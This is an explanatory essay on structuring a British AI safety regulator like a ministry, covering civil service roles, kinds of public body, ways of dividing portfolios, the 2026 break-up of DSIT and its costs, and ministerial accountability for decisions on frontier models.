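# Running an AI safety regulator like a ministry: a political head, permanent officials and divided portfolios

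## What a ministry is and what an AI safety authority has to do

A ministry is a part of central government headed by a politician, the minister, and staffed by permanent officials, also known as civil servants. The minister answers to parliament for what the ministry does and can be dismissed by the prime minister or the government. Officials are hired on merit and stay when ministers change, a custom that in Britain goes back to the nineteenth century. Each ministry has a portfolio, the set of subjects for which its minister is responsible, such as health or defence.

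An AI safety authority is a national body that would set and enforce safety rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does part of this job by testing frontier models, but it has no regulatory powers. A government that wanted a full authority would have to decide who leads it, who works in it and who can overrule it. Ministries have established answers to these questions, but the answers may not suit AI. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date in months, while ministries grew up around subjects such as roads and taxes, where last year's knowledge is still mostly good.

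### The parts of a ministry

Britain calls its ministries departments. Until July 2026 the one responsible for AI was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 8 July, two weeks before the government announced DSIT's abolition, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned its two most senior people. The committee's transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), is a good guide to who does what.

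Liz Kendall, the secretary of state, was the department's senior minister, an elected MP who had held the post for about ten months. When the chair asked for her most significant achievements, she named public money for British AI companies, a ban on social media services for under-16s, and her efforts to bring more women into science and technology. These were political choices, and another minister with the same officials and budget might have made quite different ones. Departments normally also have several junior ministers, each responsible for part of the portfolio.

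Emran Mian, who gave evidence beside her, was the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. According to *Permanent secretaries*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a permanent secretary advises the secretary of state on policy, runs the department and its budget day to day, and oversees its arm's-length bodies, which carry out government work outside a minister's daily direction. The prime minister makes the appointment, but normally has to choose from candidates who have come through a competition on merit. The post is permanent in the sense that an election does not by itself end the appointment, but by January 2026, 12 of the 20 department heads had changed since the general election of 2024.

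Ministers account to parliament for policy and its results, while the permanent secretary accounts to the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, for how the department spends its money. A permanent secretary who thinks a decision would misuse public money can ask for a letter of direction, in which the minister formally orders the department to go ahead. The letter records that the decision was the minister's. The permanent secretary's responsibility for spending also covers bodies that the department funds but does not run. Sarah Munby, an earlier permanent secretary, wrote in DSIT's accountability statement that in most cases she remained ultimately responsible to parliament for what those bodies spent.

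Directors general rank below the permanent secretary. Each runs a broad field through directorates, which are teams that know one subject well. HM Treasury (2026), the finance ministry, has a director general for financial services with two directorates, one of them for financial stability. Its director general for international matters has three, including one for economic crime and sanctions. Advice usually passes through these levels before it reaches a minister, which takes time but gives several experienced people a chance to catch a mistake.

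The last part, the select committee, is outside the department. It is a group of MPs from several parties whom the House of Commons appoints to examine a department's work. Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* reproduces the remit of DSIT's committee, which covers the department's "expenditure, administration and policy" and the public bodies attached to it. Eleven MPs attended the 8 July session, which included 105 questions.

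Twenty-seven consecutive questions among those concerned research funding. Physicists feared for their jobs because the Science and Technology Facilities Council had a flat budget and rising costs. The council belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), an arm's-length body. DSIT was UKRI's sponsoring department, meaning the ministry that funded it and answered for it in parliament. Kendall told the MPs that politicians set the broad framework and UKRI decides in detail where the money goes. Mian described the same division. One MP asked whether Kendall would overrule the council if its decisions put British physics at risk, but she declined to answer a hypothetical question. The chair, Chi Onwurah, said the committee was "very confused as to who is accountable and responsible".

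Both witnesses seem to have described the system correctly, yet the MPs still could not find anyone to hold to account for the decision they cared about. An arm's-length AI safety regulator would lead to the same exchange over a more serious matter. If it let a dangerous model go on sale, MPs would ask a minister who had taken no part in the decision to explain it.

The prime minister decides which departments exist. Andy Burnham took that office in July 2026 and split DSIT's work among three departments. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister. Two weeks later, Onwurah wrote to all three departments to ask which ministers would be responsible for what (Markson 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*).

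### Kinds of public body, by distance from the minister

Much government work happens outside ministries. The Cabinet Office sorts the bodies that do it into classes, and its 2016 *Public Bodies Handbook* says a body's class should follow from "the degree of freedom that body needs from ministerial control". The table lists the classes from the closest to ministers to the most distant. Most of its examples come from the government's shorter guidance, *Public bodies*.

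| Kind of body | Relation to ministers | Who runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial department | A minister heads it and answers for it in parliament | Minister and permanent secretary, with civil servants | HM Treasury |
| Executive agency | Legally part of a department, which sets its policy, but with its own management | A chief executive whom the minister appoints, with civil servants | Met Office (weather forecasts) |
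| Non-departmental public body | Outside the department; ministers set a strategic framework and answer for the body in parliament | A board whose chair ministers normally appoint; in most cases the staff are not civil servants | Environment Agency |
| Non-ministerial department | A department with no minister of its own; sponsoring ministers account for it in parliament | Senior officials, with civil servants | Food Standards Agency |
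| Statutory commission | Parliament creates it by law; the most distant ones are outside the government altogether | Commissioners, with their own staff | Electoral Commission |

"Statutory commission" is a looser term than the others and is not one of the Cabinet Office's classes. It covers bodies created by law and run by a group of commissioners, some of which are much less independent of ministers than the Electoral Commission. In *Public bodies*, the Institute for Government counts the Electoral Commission among a small number of parliamentary bodies, which typically get their money directly from parliament.

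The Cabinet Office tells departments to treat a new body as a last resort, and a department that wants one has to work through a series of questions in the handbook. One question is whether the department could do the job internally. The grounds for creating a separate body are a need for external technical expertise and for political impartiality. An AI safety authority clearly needs the expertise. Much of the disagreement over running it like a ministry is about whether it needs the impartiality, since some of its decisions look like technical findings and others look like political judgements about how much danger the public should accept.

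A public body's official label is only a rough guide to its independence. Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces, described itself as an executive agency in its accounts as early as 2015. The Cabinet Office did not classify it as one until 2020, and the Institute for Government found no sign of a major change in its funding, governance or work. A regulator's independence depends on who appoints its head, who funds it and who can give it orders.

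### The six tasks of an AI safety authority

Wherever it stood among these bodies, an AI safety authority would have six tasks.

1. Set risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a stated level of danger above which a company may not train or release a model without further safeguards. One threshold might cover models that can copy themselves to other computers without human help, an ability that AISI already studies.
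2. Write rules. Rules turn a threshold into duties for companies: which tests they must run, what they must report and how soon, and which safeguards are good enough.
3. Obtain access to models and test them. Testing before release requires a company to open up a product that the public has not yet seen. Testing after release matters too, because users find abilities and weaknesses that the developer missed.
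4. Investigate incidents. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He ordered an urgent investigation and asked for two further reviews, one of them covering every department's cyber defences. An AI safety authority would bring to such work a standing team and the right to question the developer of the model involved.
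5. Restrict or stop a model. The authority could order a company to delay a release, limit who may use a model, or withdraw it. Without this power the thresholds and rules are only advice.
6. Advise government and deal with other countries. Ministers need someone to explain what the newest models can do, and a model that one country restricts may still be on sale in the next.

AISI does the third task and much of the sixth. The AI Security Institute website lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, though the page is older than the move to the Cabinet Office. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists tests before and after release on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Companies give AISI this access by agreement, as the government intended. Its founding overview, *Introducing the AI Safety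 Institute*, gives the institute's purpose as informing policy and providing technical tools for regulation, which leaves the regulating to another body.

AISI's advice does reach the Prime Minister. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. He cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI was also to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies. Also on 30 November, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but AISI had no power to order them to do either.

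No single body in Britain handles the remaining tasks. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, the data protection regulator looks at AI that handles personal data, and the financial regulator looks at AI in banks. This works better when the danger comes from a particular use than when it comes from the model itself, which may have thousands of uses. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforcement powers over the companies that develop general-purpose models.

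### Two versions of the idea

In the simpler version, the regulator is a unit inside a ministry, such as a directorate or an executive agency. The minister would answer for it along with the rest of the portfolio, and the permanent secretary would answer for its money. AISI already has this position. Its official government page, *AI Security Institute*, describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. If parliament gave it powers for the other tasks, Britain would have a regulator of this kind without creating a new body. The advantage is closeness to power, as the letter to Burnham illustrates.

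The drawback is that AISI shares its minister with other business and moves when departments are reorganised. Penketh noted in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Burnham appointed a minister of state for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet. But Dunlop pointed out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that his responsibilities are split between two departments. She also put the cost of reorganising departments at up to hundreds of millions of pounds, much of it in hidden losses of productivity. AISI does not seem to have suffered badly so far, since it was advising the prime minister on the state of the field four months after the move. Still, it moved because a new prime minister wanted to reorganise departments, not because its own work required it.

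In the more ambitious version, the regulator is built like a ministry, with a political head whose whole job is AI safety, permanent officials below, and divisions with subject portfolios. Some divisions could follow AISI's research areas, such as cyber misuse or the ability of AI systems to evade human control. The political head would answer in parliament for all six tasks.

Among British public bodies, an AI safety regulator run like a ministry would most resemble a very small ministerial department. That would be unusual, because Britain has often taken regulation out of politicians' hands. The Food Standards Agency and the energy regulator Ofgem, for example, are departments without ministers. The Institute for Government explains that governments have thought direct political oversight "unnecessary or inappropriate" for what such departments do. The argument for having a minister is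 that a decision to release or stop a frontier model determines how much risk everyone else must bear, and voters should be able to remove whoever makes it. The argument against is that a minister would face the same pressures as other politicians, such as AI companies promising jobs or an approaching election.

Having its own minister would not make the authority permanent, either. DSIT had a secretary of state in the cabinet and responsibility for AI, and it lasted a little over three years.

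## Portfolios: dividing responsibility by subject

A division of an authority can have a portfolio of subjects, just as a minister can. It lets outsiders see whom to approach, and lets staff see who prepares a decision and whose budget pays for it. For an AI safety authority, responsibility is divided at two levels. The prime minister has to choose a ministry for the authority, which also determines what else its minister will handle. The head of the authority then has to divide the six tasks among the staff.

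### Four ways to divide the work

Luther Gulick, an American scholar of public administration who helped President Franklin Roosevelt plan the reorganisation of the federal government, drew up the standard list of ways to divide government work in *Notes on the Theory of Organization* (1937). He observed that every public employee serves some purpose, uses some process, deals with certain people or things, and works in a certain place. A nurse who vaccinates children at a Boston school could work for a health department (purpose), a nursing service that supplies every department (process), a children's bureau (clientele) or an office that runs all public services in Boston (place). Each arrangement would separate her from colleagues she would have in the others.

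Grouping by purpose puts everyone who contributes to a result under one head, who then has few excuses for failing to produce it. Grouping by process lets specialists learn from each other and share expensive equipment, but they can come to care more about their craft than about its purpose. An office that serves one clientele or one place is convenient for the public but tends to be mediocre at some of its many tasks. Gulick did not think any one basis was best, and compared the search for one to the alchemists' search for the philosopher's stone. He expected a government that divided its work in one way to need some means of coordinating it in the others.

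Herbert Simon criticized the list in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), arguing that purpose and process overlap. A typist moves her fingers to type, types to produce a letter, and produces the letter to answer an inquiry, so typing is both the purpose of moving her fingers and the process that produces the letter. Likewise, testing AI models is a process for a safety authority but the whole purpose of its testing team. Simon was right about the labels, but it is still true that people who share a manager coordinate fairly easily, while others need some other arrangement.

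In 1918 a British committee under Lord Haldane, a former war minister and lord chancellor, reviewed the machinery of government. It reached a firmer answer than Gulick did two decades later. The committee compared dividing government by the people served with dividing it by the service performed. A ministry for children and another for the unemployed would each need its own doctors and teachers, and the committee feared a "Lilliputian administration" of small offices that did many things badly. It recommended division by service, with ten fields that included health, education, defence, and research and information. It also accepted that services overlap, and wanted departments to cooperate where one had a secondary interest in another's subject.

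Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects a minister's control of a portfolio more strongly than British practice does. Under Article 65, the chancellor sets general policy guidelines, ministers run their portfolios independently and on their own responsibility within those guidelines, and the cabinet as a whole settles disagreements between ministers. A chancellor therefore cannot simply take an issue away from the minister in charge of it. In October 2022, when ministers could not agree on how long Germany's last three nuclear power stations should run, Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the argument with a written instruction under his guideline power. The letter was major news because chancellors rarely use this power openly.

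The protection covers the work inside a portfolio but not its borders, which a new German chancellor may redraw. In May 2025 Friedrich Merz set up a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation with units from several other ministries. In July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up Britain's technology ministry.

### Dividing an AI safety authority

Inside an AI safety authority, Gulick's category of purpose corresponds to the risk that a team tries to prevent, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Process corresponds to the team's task, such as writing rules, testing or enforcement, and clientele corresponds to the companies. Place has no exact counterpart because people can use a model anywhere, but the closest is the sector where the model is used, such as hospitals, banks or schools.

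Suppose a company brings the authority a new model before release. Tests show that it can break into a well-defended company network without help and guide a person with modest laboratory training through difficult steps in making a dangerous virus. Both dangers are within AISI's field. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs that its focus included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle 2025). The cyber half of the example has largely happened. In April 2026 UK ministers told companies that AISI had found Anthropic's new model, Mythos, to be substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models (*Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* 2026).

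The table follows the imaginary model through each way of dividing the authority.

| Division by | What stays together | What the division splits or duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | All the biologists in one team, all the cyber specialists in another | Two teams negotiate access with the same company and test the same safeguards; neither is responsible for the model as a whole |
| Task | One access agreement and one set of testing equipment | Rules, testing and enforcement each need their own biologist and cyber specialist; findings go through two handovers |
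| Company | Everything the authority knows about one developer | Every company team needs both kinds of specialist; two similar models may get different verdicts |
| Sector of use | Knowledge of how banks or hospitals really use AI | Each sector team examines the same cyber ability; the virus belongs to no sector |

Dividing portfolios by sector works worst for biological weapons. It resembles Britain's present approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI at the point of use, but a regulator of banks or hospitals would not be watching where someone used AI to make such a weapon.

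Dividing by risk has the clearest advantage, because people who understand a particular danger well are scarce. But it can let through models whose combined risk is higher than any one team would accept. Suppose the cyber team and the biological team each refuse any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If a new model has a 0.8 in 1,000 chance in each area, both teams approve it, and the public bears about a 1.6 in 1,000 chance of at least one catastrophe. With a third team for loss of control, a model could pass every check and still carry a total risk of almost 3 in 1,000. Nobody can measure such chances this precisely, but the same problem arises with rough grades such as "medium" and "high". Someone above the teams has to set a limit for the whole model and divide it among them, much as a finance ministry divides a budget.

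The teams may also want different safeguards. Cyber specialists might favour releasing the model first to the people who defend networks, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Biologists might see no comparable benefit in early release to anyone, and want the model to refuse a whole class of questions. Germany's rule could let each head of division decide on safeguards in their own field, but the company has one model and one release date, so the release decision is a joint one. Article 65 gives such matters to the cabinet. The equivalent in an authority would be a board of the division heads, with its chair deciding when they cannot agree.

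Division by task avoids the duplicate access talks but requires handovers, since the people who write a threshold for biological risk would not be the people who monitor whether models are approaching it. Division by company is attractive while there are only a handful of frontier developers, and banking supervisors use something like it for the largest banks. But it puts the same officials in daily contact with the same firm, which can make them too sympathetic to it.

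A workable compromise is to divide teams by risk and appoint one official to lead the work on each model. This case lead would negotiate access once, collect every team's findings and bring the board a single recommendation. Staff would answer to both their team head and the case lead, so someone would have to settle whose work comes first. That seems a smaller problem than the others, because the head of the authority can resolve such disputes quickly, whereas a gap between two teams may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

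### The break-up of Britain's technology department

The same problems look much worse between ministries, where the people on either side of a boundary answer to different politicians. Britain tried to solve them for technology by building one large portfolio. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments, and his successor, Keir Starmer, enlarged it. The Government Digital Service, which builds the government's websites and shared software, moved there from the Cabinet Office in 2024. Responsibility for cyber security followed in June 2025, according to DSIT (2026), which was published six days before the government announced the department's end. For part of this time one junior minister, Feryal Clark, was responsible for AISI, AI regulation, AI opportunities and cyber security, according to the UK government's page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary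 of State for AI and Digital Government*.

In July 2026 Burnham divided the portfolio again. He also grouped the core of the Cabinet Office with his own staff in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The table shows where work on AI and related subjects went. It draws on Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) and *After DSIT*, an analysis by the Institute of Directors, a business association.

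| Subject | Where it is after the break-up |
|---|---|
| AISI, overall AI strategy, use of AI in the civil service | Cabinet Office |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors; science | Business department |
| Cyber security policy, digital government, online safety | Culture department |
| AI Economics Institute | Shared between the prime minister's office and the Treasury |
| National Cyber Security Centre (technical advice and response) | Stayed in GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
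| AI skills | Stayed in the Department for Work and Pensions |

Narayan, the AI minister, works in the Cabinet Office and the business department, but cyber security policy has gone to Lisa Nandy's culture department, which also covers football, museums and the BBC.

The government's main reason was that technology is no longer a subject of its own. Its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, called technology and innovation the foundation of all industry, culture and public services, and said that DSIT's functions would have most effect inside the departments responsible for those areas. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, made much the same argument in the House of Lords, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that putting research beside business and trade would help to turn discoveries into products. The government moved AI towards the centre of government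 instead because, as a minister told the Lords in an exchange quoted by Computer Weekly, it affects every area of policy.

City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* offered a less flattering explanation, reporting that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials there had resented losing digital government in 2024. The outcome only partly fits his account, since the Cabinet Office gained AI strategy and AISI but the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

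Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, argued that the creation of DSIT had been a rare reorganisation with a clear logic. The department could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's own digital systems, and it was just emerging from the disruption of being set up. She conceded that it had lacked influence at first, but thought that if this was Burnham's concern, he should have backed the department. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

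In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026), several people who knew the old arrangements welcomed the change. Greg Clark, a former business secretary and science minister, said that government had too many silos. George Freeman, a former science minister in DSIT, complained that the department had concentrated on AI at the expense of other technologies. Diana Beech, a former adviser there, thought scientists had become too comfortable making their case to people who already agreed with them. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, approved of a different part of the change, arguing in *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* that the culture department's lead on disinformation brought some order to a scattered subject.

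These points are reasonable, but they concern science funding, industry and the media. Hardly anyone in the debate asked whether frontier models would be safer under the new structure. The Institute of Directors came closest, suggesting that a stronger centre might speed up cross-sector AI regulation. Two industry groups, Startup Coalition and TechUK, warned instead that the upheaval would slow AISI's work.

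Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy, the three secretaries of state who had taken over DSIT's work, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in a letter on 8 September that a small number of policy areas and some corporate functions still had no settled department, and that some staff did not know where they would work. The ministers expected to finish the transfers by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). That would be about ten weeks after the government announced the change, which it could have planned before making it public.

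Parliament's committees follow departments, so they had to be rearranged too. The committee that had questioned DSIT became the Science and Technology Committee. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the committee's official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, the small office that gives ministers scientific advice. When the chair of the business committee wrote to Narayan about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied on Cabinet Office letterhead that the full range of possible interventions remained under consideration.

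### What a reorganisation costs

The usual figures for the cost of a new department come from the Institute for Government's 2019 report *Creating and dismantling government departments*. The institute put the direct costs at £15 million or more, and estimated that lost productivity could add as much as another £34 million. The productivity estimate assumes that a fifth of the staff are a fifth less productive for ten months, according to *MoG changes* (Dunton, 2025), a history of reorganisations for the magazine Civil Service World.

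Under those assumptions, each affected official loses two months of work, and the department loses 4% of its output for ten months, or about 3.3% of a year's output. If the institute valued that output at the cost of the staff, £34 million implies a staff bill of roughly £1 billion a year, so the figure is for a large department. The loss is proportional to each assumption, so it doubles to £68 million if the disruption lasts twenty months, and rises to £85 million if it affects half the staff for ten months.

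Ten months looks optimistic, since the 2020 merger of the Foreign Office with the international development department took more than two years. It cost at least £24.7 million, not counting disruption or a new finance system. In one middle-management grade, the share of staff leaving each year almost doubled, from 5.3% to 10.4%. Dunlop's figure of hundreds of millions, also from the 2019 report, includes new IT and aligning the salaries of officials who had been on different pay scales.

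Nobody can properly check these estimates against results. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament, has found that departments generally do not track the costs and benefits of reorganising, so it cannot tell whether the changes were worth the money.

For AISI, the lost time matters more than the money. Even if its whole budget of £66 million went on salaries, it would lose only about £2 million on the institute's assumptions. But each affected person would also lose two months, which is a long time when models are improving as fast as they are now. MPs had seen similar delays after digital government moved into DSIT in 2024, and found that the move had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans (Trendall 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). They thought the Cabinet Office had been the right place for digital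 government all along, but that it was unrealistic to recommend moving it back at that stage of the parliament.

### Whether any boundary can hold

Nick Hillman, a former adviser to a science minister, makes the best case for not worrying too much about how policy areas are divided between departments. He argues that any division will put some boundary in an awkward place, and that it matters more whether the ministers are competent and the prime minister listens to them (Hillman 2026, in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*). He notes that the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence tend to last from one government to the next, while skills, higher education and research move between departments most often.

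AI is a harder case than research. Haldane's test was to name the service a department performs, but AI is a technique that nearly every service will use. The Institute of Directors doubted whether it was a single policy issue. A ministry for AI would be a little like a ministry for electricity in 1918, with a claim to oversee every factory, hospital and railway but without full control of any. The government's reasoning in July was sound on this point.

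AI safety may still have a natural boundary. Preventing disasters from the most capable models is a service in Haldane's sense, with a definite object, a small number of companies to deal with, and a staff with related skills. AISI's history supports this. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary unit that became a permanent institute the same year (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, statement to the House of Lords). The government has since kept it whole through three prime ministers, a change of name and a move to another department, while the much wider portfolio around it lasted three years.

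Even a narrow portfolio requires work with other departments. AISI may discover that a model can break into networks, but other officials have to get the networks repaired. In April 2026 AISI and cyber security policy were both in DSIT, and the letter about Mythos reached business leaders a week after Anthropic announced the model. The same warning would now have to pass from the Cabinet Office to the culture department, and GCHQ's technical experts would also be involved. Governments have three common remedies for this problem, and Britain has used two of them for AI.

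Joint ministers are the cheapest option. Narayan can see both AISI's findings and the business department's plans for growth, and raise either in cabinet. Dom Hallas, who runs Startup Coalition, called the end of DSIT clearly bad but thought that if anyone could make up for it, Narayan could. The weakness is that a joint minister relies on other people's resources. The Institute of Directors pointed out that Narayan has no department of his own, with its budget and capacity to get things done. Johnson thought that no single minister could bring together all the parts of government that deal with AI.

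Narayan's first months suggest that he can at least speak on subjects assigned to other ministers. On 12 October he announced plans to strengthen the government's cyber defences with frontier AI, to set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should do more to protect essential services (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Much of this is cyber security, which had gone to Nandy. Either the departments were coordinating well or the AI minister was already working outside his portfolio, and in both cases the work did not follow the division made in July.

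A central taskforce is a stronger option when a subject affects every department. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government told Dunton that anything affecting all of government has to be run from the centre, a lesson he drew from the Department for Exiting the European Union. Theresa May set up that department in 2016 to manage Brexit, but other departments saw it as an upstart and resisted its instructions, and it closed in January 2020. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office fits Durrant's advice.

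Burnham's AI Taskforce is less clearly designed. Ministers compared it to the Covid Vaccines Taskforce, whose success they credited to its being an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs it and reports to the prime minister, and the taskforce reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. It is based with Louise Haigh, the Cabinet Office's secretary of state. One decision may therefore involve consulting many people. The Vaccines Taskforce also had a measurable goal, whereas the AI Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. Safety comes in mainly through AISI, which is in the same office, and through Jade Leung. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of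 the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be the taskforce's security adviser. Her holding both posts is a sensible link, but it lasts only as long as she stays.

Cabinet committees are designed to settle disputes between departments. These groups of ministers make decisions that bind the whole government, so the full cabinet doesn't have to discuss everything (Institute for Government's *Cabinet committees*). They do slowly and in private roughly what Article 65 requires of the German cabinet. They would be too slow to decide on each model, but well suited to setting a standing rule for who acts when AISI finds a dangerous ability.

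In May 2026 Britain had a cabinet committee for digital matters and technology. The UK government's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2026) shows that the prime minister chaired it and that the chancellor and the technology secretary were members. Burnham abolished it in September, when he cut the number of committees and sub-committees from twelve to seven. By then AI policy was divided among three departments, and no remaining committee had a brief for technology. If Narayan and Nandy disagreed about the cyber security bill, they would have to take the dispute to a committee set up for something else, to the full cabinet or to Burnham.

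## Ministerial responsibility: who answers for a decision

A cabinet committee or the prime minister can settle a dispute between two departments, but if the result is bad, parliament will still want an explanation, which in Britain comes from a minister. People who want a politician to head an AI safety authority usually want this arrangement because it gives the public one identifiable person to question and blame. However, British ministers have often been able to shift the blame to others.

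### Answering, correcting and resigning

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An AI company that publishes a long report on its own safety tests is being open, but it is accountable only if somebody can question it about the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

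Ministerial responsibility is the form of accountability in which the minister is the actor and parliament is the forum. It covers everything the department does, including things the minister knew nothing about. It is a convention that courts do not enforce, so its force comes from MPs, the press and the prime minister. It includes three duties that people often run together:

- Answering means telling parliament what happened and why. This duty is strict. The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for ministers, expects anyone who knowingly misleads parliament to offer to resign.
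- Correcting means putting a mistake right, for example by paying compensation or changing a procedure.
- Resigning means giving up the post.

Resignation gets the most attention but is rare. In *The Individual Responsibility of Ministers* (1956), the political scientist S. E. Finer counted only about twenty resignations in a century. He thought they depended less on how serious the failure was than on whether the minister was willing to go, the prime minister refused protection and the party was angry. Amber Rudd resigned as home secretary in 2018, during the scandal over her department's treatment of long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants. But the reason she gave was misinforming MPs about targets for removing people, which was a failure to answer properly to Parliament.

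In AI safety, explaining and correcting a mistake matters more than resigning over it. If an authority missed a dangerous ability in a model, a quick and truthful account would help companies and other governments protect themselves, while a resignation would help hardly anyone.

### Decisions in the minister's name

No minister can personally take every decision that the law gives to ministers. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War an official had signed an order taking over a food company's factory, and the company objected that the people who legally held that power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, the senior judge, rejected the objection, saying that government could not function if ministers had to decide everything themselves and that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own.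 If a minister gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it, the minister would have to answer for that in parliament.

The Carltona principle makes one person answerable for thousands of decisions, but it has limits. In 1973 a junior minister signed the order that interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape, because the law had required the secretary of state to consider the detention personally. The principle also does not normally cover a separate legal body, such as a regulator with its own board.

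If parliament gave a minister the power to stop a model, officials in AISI could normally use it in the minister's name, since AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. If parliament gave the power to a separate authority, that authority's own head or board would decide. Either law would need to state clearly whether the minister must personally take the most serious decisions, because a developer with a product worth billions would test any ambiguity in court.

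The permanent secretary, rather than the minister, normally answers personally for spending, as the department's accounting officer. Treasury rules require this official to check that spending is lawful, meets parliament's standards of conduct, gives good value and can work in practice. On other subjects, officials who appear before a committee speak for their minister.

The best-known clash between a minister and an accounting officer concerned the Pergau Dam in Malaysia. In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary of Britain's overseas aid department, objected that the dam was a bad use of £234 million in aid. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, ordered him in writing to proceed. Auditors later exposed the disagreement, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. Hurd stayed in office, but nobody could say that officials had misled him. If the chief scientist of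 an AI safety authority could ask for a similar written order before a minister approved a model against advice, MPs would at least know who had made the decision.

### The argument for a political head

The case for putting a minister in charge has three steps:

1. How much risk from AI a country should accept is a value judgement.
2. Value judgements on the public's behalf belong to people whom voters can remove.
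3. A minister is such a person, so a minister should decide how much AI risk to accept.

The claim that acceptable risk is a value judgement is strong. Testers can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a hospital's computers, but testing cannot show whether faster medical research would justify that danger. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. The question of how safe is safe enough is close to a pure example.

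Values also affect findings that look technical. Suppose testers put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Blocking a safe model would do harm *B*, and releasing a dangerous one would do harm *R*. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *R*). If a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the authority should block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Two teams with identical test results could therefore reason correctly and still reach opposite verdicts because they weighed the harms differently. Officials make many small judgements of this kind, for example when they decide to stop testing. A minister cannot make them all but could settle roughly how much worse one error is than the other.

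This step is weak because many disputes about AI are about facts. Nearly everyone would refuse a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and would probably accept one with a one-in-a-billion chance. People who disagree about a real model often disagree about where its risk falls between those numbers. An election does not help settle that, and a minister has no special skill at estimating it.

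Democracies do not always let voters remove the people who make value judgements, attractive as that idea is. Judges and juries weigh harm and blame, and independent regulators make choices that affect public safety. Voters also have only one vote to cover many subjects, and can use it at most a few times a decade. Liz Kendall lost her post as technology secretary after less than a year, without a general election, because a new prime minister abolished her department. A minister who approved a model might have left office long before it did harm.

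Removing a minister works best when a mistake shows quickly and the next minister can reverse it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, a mistake may not show quickly, and the next minister may be unable to reverse it because people can keep running their copies after the developer withdraws the model. Foreigners harmed by the model also have no vote. These objections weaken the case for relying on elections, but they do not favour leaving the decision to company executives, whom the public cannot remove.

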